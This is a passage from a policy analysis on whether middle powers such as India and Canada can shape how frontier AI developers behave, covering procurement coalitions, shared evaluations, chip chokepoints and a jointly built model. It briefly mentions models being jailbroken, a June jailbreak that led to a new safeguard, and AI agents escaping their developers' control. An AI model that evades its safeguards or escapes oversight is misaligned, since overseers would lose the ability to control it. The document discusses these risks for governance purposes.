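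Canada can keep some of its promises without new legislation. It can publish evaluations in the agreed format, add tests to the repository and open a confidential channel for AI company employees to report dangers. Its safety institute's unpublished report on OpenAI may not count as an evaluation under the Paris call, but releasing the non-sensitive parts would show other governments what Canada thinks it has promised.

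## Can middle powers change what frontier developers do?

Middle powers can sometimes get a frontier developer to change a product or hand over information. There is little evidence that any of them, alone or together, has changed how a company trains its models or stopped a release. Sceptics conclude that countries like India and Canada should concentrate on using AI well and defending themselves against misuse. Supporters of joint action reply that these countries have never backed a common demand with serious money or market access, so nobody knows what such a demand would achieve.

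### Why Leicht thinks outside pressure fails

Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* criticizes AI safety campaigners for trying to influence Washington through governments in Brussels, London or Ottawa. They do this because American and Chinese companies make the decisions that worry them. Leicht thinks this approach no longer works.

Leicht argues that control over AI at home has become a strategic aim in Washington and that resisting foreign rules wins votes. He sees no way that a US government would let another country dictate its AI policy, and he expects even a Democratic administration to be unenthusiastic about European regulation of American companies. He also gives little weight to the call made at the UN for "red lines" that AI must not cross, because the UN has no power over an issue when a major power objects.

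Foreign law is also hard to enforce when it does apply, because a developer that finds a European rule too expensive can ask the US government for help and use its own economic weight to resist. Leicht considers the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice very effective on paper, but he doubts that Europe would enforce it against a company that found it a real burden. He is also unsure how much it adds to the transparency that California's law already requires.

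In his account, the EU's data-protection law took hold because officials negotiated it before politicians and voters paid much attention. By the time opposition grew, companies had already built their compliance systems. AI rules now attract political and public attention while officials are still negotiating them.

Leicht also thinks the attempt does harm. American opponents of safety rules can dismiss them as a European import, and campaigners who announce a plan to constrain American firms from abroad make Washington more hostile to treaties. At home, these campaigners seem to be asking their country to use its limited influence for everyone else's benefit. Some have hesitated to support European data centres and models for fear of adding another competitor to the race, which makes them less popular with European ministers.

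Other sceptics reach similar conclusions for different reasons. In a newspaper column, *Middle Powers In The Fourth Industrial Era*, the Indian politician Tewari (2026) argues that middle powers depend on a great-power order that they criticise but cannot shape. The older liberal order let them help set norms in exchange for military and diplomatic support. In *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, Newman (2026) argues that private firms, not states, are writing the rules of AI. If Newman is right, Washington's refusal matters a little less than Leicht thinks, because a middle power could bargain with the companies directly.

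Events in 2026 mostly support Leicht's view of Washington. In New Delhi, the US government rejected global governance of AI, and it signed neither of the autumn declarations on frontier AI. His claim about national interest looks weaker, since the leaders of 20 countries signed an appeal for mandatory testing.

The Tumbler Ridge shooting also fits poorly with Leicht's account of timing. OpenAI opened its protocols to Canada's safety institute when public attention peaked. Attention helped Canada because the victims were Canadian and the demand was narrow. His rule may hold for general laws on frontier models but fail for a government responding to a disaster on its own territory.

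### Would deployment be a better use of effort?

Leicht wants safety advocates to help middle powers prepare for AI that they cannot control. Criminals with access to powerful models will look for rich populations with slow governments. A government that cannot regulate the model has to pay for defences, which might include better network security or faster detection of new diseases. Leicht favours funding defensive technology early, so that it spreads before the dangerous capabilities do.

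He also argues that if American AI systems replace workers in the United States, the US government can tax the profits and redistribute them, but if they replace workers in Toronto or Chennai, much of the income moves abroad. Countries that feel they have no better option might then start conflicts or try to halt AI development by cutting off parts of the chip supply chain.

RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026), a commentary by three guest authors for a London defence think tank, is more optimistic. McDonald, Attridge and MacEachern argue that factories, hospitals and shipping companies rarely need the best model. A model near the front of the field is good enough if people build it properly into their work. They propose a British-Canadian partnership with five parts:

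- a joint fund for military AI that is close to practical use
- shared procurement, standards and verification
- joint testing by the two countries' safety institutes
- military test sites and war games
- staff exchanges, a bilateral visa, and higher public-sector pay for specialists

Canada would bring its three AI research institutes and nearly £43.4 billion of new defence spending over five years, though only part of that could go to AI. It is also the first country outside the EU to join SAFE, a £150 billion European defence-buying programme. Under the proposal, allies in Asia and Europe would ideally join the partnership later. The proposal does not discuss India.

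Leicht's *Import Imperatives* gives a good reason to doubt that near-frontier models are always enough. Attackers can steal leading models, jailbreak them or use open ones that are almost as good, so a country with weaker AI than its adversaries accepts a gap in its security. A hospital can use last year's model to schedule appointments, but that model may not be able to protect its network. India had this problem in the summer, when its cyber agency tested payment systems with substitutes for Mythos.

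Governments face less of a trade-off than small campaign groups between promoting AI deployment and putting pressure on developers. Leicht is right that a charity with ten employees has to choose, and that ministers may stop listening to people who seem to have other loyalties. But Canada already funds a safety institute and a computing programme while pursuing an online-harms bill. Deployment can even give a government more influence over developers, because they want to keep a large customer, though that influence weakens once switching suppliers becomes too difficult.

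Resilience also protects people much better against some dangers than others. Faster software repairs would limit the damage from a criminal with a hacking tool, but they would help far less against a model that its own developer could not control, the danger that prompted the September appeal.

### Carnegie's four scenarios

How much deployment can achieve depends partly on how the technology develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) is a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. It sorts possible futures by the speed of progress at the frontier and by the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives.

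The scenario called Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large gap. One or a few companies build systems that others cannot easily copy. These companies learn to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, and export controls help preserve the American lead in chips. The US government then has the means and the motive to restrict access, and the public gets the most powerful systems late or never.

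The table matches the other three scenarios to the remaining combinations based on their names. That matching is an inference, as is everything in the columns on India and Canada.

| Carnegie's scenario | Progress and gap | India (inference) | Canada (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast, large | Badly exposed; has users and engineers but no input that the US cannot replace | Exposed, with a better chance of government access through intelligence and military ties |
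| Tiered Access | Slow, large | Has time to negotiate but could land in a second tier, as under the Biden-era chip rule | Probably in the top tier |
| Transform or Die | Fast, small | Cheap models everywhere; its outsourcing industry would face a sudden shock | Cheap models everywhere; slow adoption by businesses would be costly |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow, small | Probably its best case, given its public digital systems and many languages | A good market for Cohere, if Canadian firms buy |

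The three Carnegie analysts judge that leverage at a bottleneck in the supply chain helps middle powers in almost every future, and helps most where AI most threatens their standing. Where the right choice is unclear, they advise governments to keep their options open, gather information and hedge against the worst outcomes. They also warn that waiting for certainty can do harm, and cite Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s as a risk that succeeded. The two variables are not fully independent, since enormous computing projects could both speed up progress and widen the gap.

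Events in June 2026 fit more than one scenario. Washington cut off foreign users, as it might in Chokepoint World, but Anthropic reported that several weaker models, including a Chinese one, could reproduce the demonstration that had prompted the ban. This suggests that the gap was small on that task.

The same variables affect what a safety policy can do. If the gap between the leading developers and the rest is large, a rule that binds two or three companies addresses most of the danger, but those companies and their government have the least reason to listen to India or Canada. If the gap is small, dozens of developers can build dangerous models, and anyone can download some of them. Middle powers would be freer to choose suppliers, but rules on developers would protect them less. RUSI's argument is most convincing if the gap is small.

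### Pooled markets and public purchasing

Safety conditions in public contracts would influence developers more if several countries imposed them together. According to Brookings, EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, equal to 13.6% of the bloc's GDP. One per cent of that spending would be €20 billion, twice the public money available for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories". In its September 2026 report, Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea commit a fixed share of their purchasing in areas such as critical infrastructure, telecommunications, defence and robotics, and open those contracts to one another's suppliers.

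The purpose is to give these countries' own companies enough guaranteed business to grow, especially in AI for factories and machines. Buyers could also use the contracts to require independent tests before release.

A buyers' group can influence a developer only if its members' business is worth more to the developer than compliance would cost. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year in each of six countries, and the tests those countries want would cost it $300 million a year, mostly through delays. If only one country demanded the tests, the company would leave that market rather than comply. If all six did, leaving would lose it $600 million a year, so it would run the tests. But if Washington then offered four of the countries lower tariffs to drop the demand, only $200 million a year would be at stake, and the company could leave the other two.

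India would bring an enormous number of users and perhaps buyers in other countries. *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026) lists India with China and the Gulf states as a growing supplier of technology to developing countries, so a condition in Indian contracts could reach those countries through Indian products. Canada would bring richer customers, such as its banks, and a safety institute that could help write the tests. The World Trade Organization's procurement agreement complicates this by limiting discrimination against foreign suppliers, although Brookings thinks governments should make full use of its security exceptions. A test that applied equally to Cohere and OpenAI would be easier to defend than a preference for domestic firms.

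Italy is a useful precedent. In March 2023 its data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy, then restored it about four weeks later with an age check and clearer ways for people to object to the use of their data. Italy had a binding law, its demands were easy to meet, and other European regulators might have followed. OpenAI changed only the service around the model, so the case is weak evidence on whether a market of that size could force a company to retrain a model or delay one worldwide.

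### Shared evaluations that become a standard

Technical skill can attract partners quickly. After Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos in April 2026, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). She named France, Germany and Canada as partners.

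A shared test becomes a standard when people with money or legal power begin to require it. Hospitals might ask for it in contracts, insurers might charge more without it, or a regulator might accept it as proof of compliance. Developers might accept the test too, since they dislike repeating similar ones for every institute. But it has to measure something real and keep up with models that change every few months.

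Canada's research on rare failures could make a common standard more rigorous. India could supply testers for languages that the international Network covers poorly, and small countries could share the cost.

The Frontier Model Forum's July guidance on multilingual testing, which used the Network's findings, is the best example so far of developers taking up such work. The evidence was good and the advice was voluntary, so companies risked little by publishing it. Anthropic did much more after the June jailbreak, adding a safeguard and promising American agencies early access to important models.

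A safety institute could have made the same technical discovery, but the finding had force because the US government had taken the product off the market. Canada or India could have the same effect only by sharing its tests with a body of comparable power, such as the EU's AI Office, or by making them a condition of entry to markets large enough to matter.

### Neutral ground for Washington and Beijing

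Middle powers could also influence frontier developers by bringing together the developers' home governments, the United States and China. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) calls countries in this position "technological swing states" and argues that research on the US-China rivalry often overlooks them. Britain wants a similar role. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but only if the United States and China take part.

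Each government would have to want something from the other that it could not easily arrange alone. China's position may be more open than its official statements suggest. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang 2026) finds that Chinese technology and policy specialists, much like their American counterparts, are sceptical of calls to slow AI but have not rejected the idea. That leaves room for talks on a narrow subject, such as a warning system for agents that escape their developers' control.

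India looks like a better host than Canada. It takes part in both BRICS and Pax Silica, though its border dispute with China is a handicap. Canada would not seem neutral to China or the United States, because it is a close US military ally but is also in a trade war with the US. It can still contribute scientific evidence, mainly through Yoshua Bengio's work.

A neutral host can bring rivals together but cannot make them want an agreement. The United States signed the text in New Delhi a year after refusing to sign in Paris, but this is weak evidence that a good host can change a superpower's position, because the New Delhi text required no American concessions.

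Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis, when inaction looks too damaging. Some safety advocates defend the UN "red lines" on similar grounds, as a text that frightened governments could use. Leicht is unconvinced because he does not expect Washington to accept foreign limits even then. But drafting in advance takes little effort, and diplomats in an emergency tend to use whatever is already written. A shared definition of an AI incident would be useful then, and India and Canada could agree on one now without asking either superpower.

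### Bargaining with chokepoints

A country that supplies something essential can ask for something in return. Europe, Japan and South Korea make the lithography machines, optics, wafers and high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Brookings treats this mutual dependence as a reason for restraint on all sides and advises against using it as a threat. A Forethought newsletter post recommends a friendlier bargain, in which allies help the United States because it needs them to stay ahead of China, and insist on continued access to frontier AI in exchange, though the post acknowledges that insisting is the hard part.

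Such a bargain can work only if Washington cannot quickly replace the supplier, the supplier can withstand the dispute, and the United States values the goods more than what it would give up by meeting the demand. A demand to preserve the supplier's cyber agency's access to Mythos might meet that last condition, but a demand not to build superintelligence almost certainly would not, as long as American leaders believe that China would continue.

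India has engineers, data and a market, but it supplies nothing to the chip industry whose loss would stop American production. Canada's critical minerals and electricity are more promising sources of leverage, although buyers can often find other mines in a few years, and a cutoff would hurt Canada's exporters first. Neither country can create a new bottleneck quickly. Vietnam, for example, hopes to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1% to 8% over ten years, according to the Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge.

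China showed in October 2025 that restricting a critical supply can change American policy. It announced new export controls on rare earths, metals that makers of chips and weapons need. Within weeks, the United States agreed to suspend for a year a rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China suspended its new controls. China has a near-monopoly on processing these metals and was willing to absorb American retaliation. Canada would find retaliation harder to absorb because it sells most of its exports to the United States.

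Two campaigning organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, have proposed a far more extreme form of pressure. As Leicht describes their plan, middle powers would jointly try to change the course of AI development by threatening to sabotage a former ally's critical digital infrastructure. He praises the organisations for being honest about what stopping superintelligence from outside would take, but points out that members could not back out once the plan starts and that any of them could gain a great deal by defecting.

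The worry behind such plans is reasonable, because a country without frontier AI has to hope that one superpower wins the race without a war, keeps its systems under control and then respects weaker states. But threatening to sabotage a nuclear-armed ally would raise the risk of war in order to lower the risk of losing control of AI. Indian and Canadian governments should not agree to such a plan and are unlikely to.

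### A jointly built frontier model

Middle powers could try to develop advanced AI together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that "bridge powers" share the costly first stage of training, along with specialised data and research. They would bet on methods that do not require matching American spending. The blueprint also argues that there is a gap in the market for reliable AI, which countries with strong courts and data protection would be well placed to fill.

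Leicht has come to support a version of this. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, an interview recorded on 19 June 2026, he estimates that it would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years. According to Reed's summary, Leicht ranks strategies from pragmatic to radical and thinks several of them probably won't happen. His support does not contradict his criticism of safety campaigners, because he had already allowed that middle powers might one day influence AI development from a position of strength.

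His figure is $125 billion a year, or roughly 0.6% of the combined GDP of the G7 countries other than the United States. Canada's share, in proportion to its GDP, would be about $13 billion a year, around nine times what it has committed to its entire public computing programme. Five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, according to Brookings, so the partners would still have to spend their money more effectively than those companies do.

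They would also have to agree on who runs the project. Brookings compares Airbus, the European aircraft maker, with Gaia-X, a plan for a European cloud. Airbus was a company with a balance sheet and binding orders from airlines, and it became a serious competitor to Boeing. Gaia-X had a standards association, little capital and no product that anyone was responsible for, and it never produced a rival to the American cloud companies.

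Canada could offer researchers, electricity and the AI company Cohere. India could offer engineers, data in many languages and a home market large enough to justify the expense. The Indian government might be reluctant to pay for a model it did not control when it already subsidises Indian ones.

A joint developer would let its owners test its models before release and delay them if necessary, which they have no power to do now. It is less clear whether it would make American companies more careful. In August 2025 OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since 2019, seven months after the Chinese firm DeepSeek had drawn worldwide attention with an open model. Competition probably influenced that decision, but publishing more has little to do with caution. A new competitor could just as easily lead the top companies to shorten their safety tests. The project would help most if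 it showed that a safer design works and sells.

### What keeps middle powers apart

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, argues for more control over AI and describes four strategies: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share resources with other countries, or hedge. None guarantees full sovereignty. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates, but adds that countries need not depend on the United States or China. Countries that choose different strategies have trouble forming a coalition. India mostly hedges, while Canada talks about sharing resources but remains closely tied to the United States.

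Elbridge Colby, the US under secretary of defense for policy, sees a more basic problem. He argued on X in July 2026 that middle powers have no coherent basis for alignment, according to GMF's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* He is not neutral, since his government benefits when these countries negotiate one at a time, but experience gives his argument some support.

Middle powers that might build AI together have rival industrial aims. European governments compete over where data centres will go, whose company will lead and who gets the jobs. Japan and South Korea don't trust each other with technology. Canada now has a large investment in Cohere, and India has its own developers to promote, so both would prefer a joint project that buys from their companies. Brookings suggests giving members rights in proportion to their contributions and taking major decisions by supermajority, so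 that no single country could block everything. Those rules would make disputes manageable, but they wouldn't make Canada, for example, want to fund a data centre in Bavaria.

**Dependence on American security and chips.** Brookings expects Washington to resist even a cautious coalition. Washington could attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, impose tariffs on semiconductors or use military relationships to discourage members. Noetra, a Japanese project that Brookings recommends as a starting point for joint work, plans to run on about 27,500 processors from the American company Nvidia. Canada is more exposed than India because it relies on the United States for defence as well as trade. India buys weapons from several countries, but it also needs American chips.

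**Separate deals.** The United States has much to offer a country that negotiates alone. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that would tell 35 governments they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Its immediate target was China's new AI organisation, but Brookings points out that the wording could also cover a coalition with no link to Beijing. It is unclear whether the letter was sent. India, as a member of Pax Silica, would have to consider that wording before joining a buyers' group with Europe.

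Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) considers Britain as a possible organiser of middle powers. Britain faces the same temptation. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes a deal with Washington that came with £31 billion of promised investment from companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Talks on Britain's digital services tax and online-safety rules have stalled, while the US government threatens 100% tariffs on countries that introduce digital services taxes.

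India and Canada have both given up digital taxes when trade with the United States was at stake. India scrapped its levy on online advertising in April 2025 as it prepared for trade talks with Washington. Canada abandoned its digital services tax that June, two days after President Trump broke off negotiations over it. Each government had more to lose from American tariffs than it could gain from the tax, and neither had arranged for other countries to share the losses from refusing. A safety rule for frontier developers would bring in no revenue, so a finance minister would find it even easier to trade away.

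Coordination is more likely to work when each country gains from cooperating even if others drop out. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws a similar lesson from earlier cyber crises, in which middle powers did better together than apart. If Canada warns India about a flaw in hospital software, India can repair its own hospitals regardless of what Washington offers other countries. A shared refusal to buy untested models is much harder to sustain, because it fails once enough members accept an exception. Brookings proposes signing binding contracts early, so that members face consequences for leaving the group.
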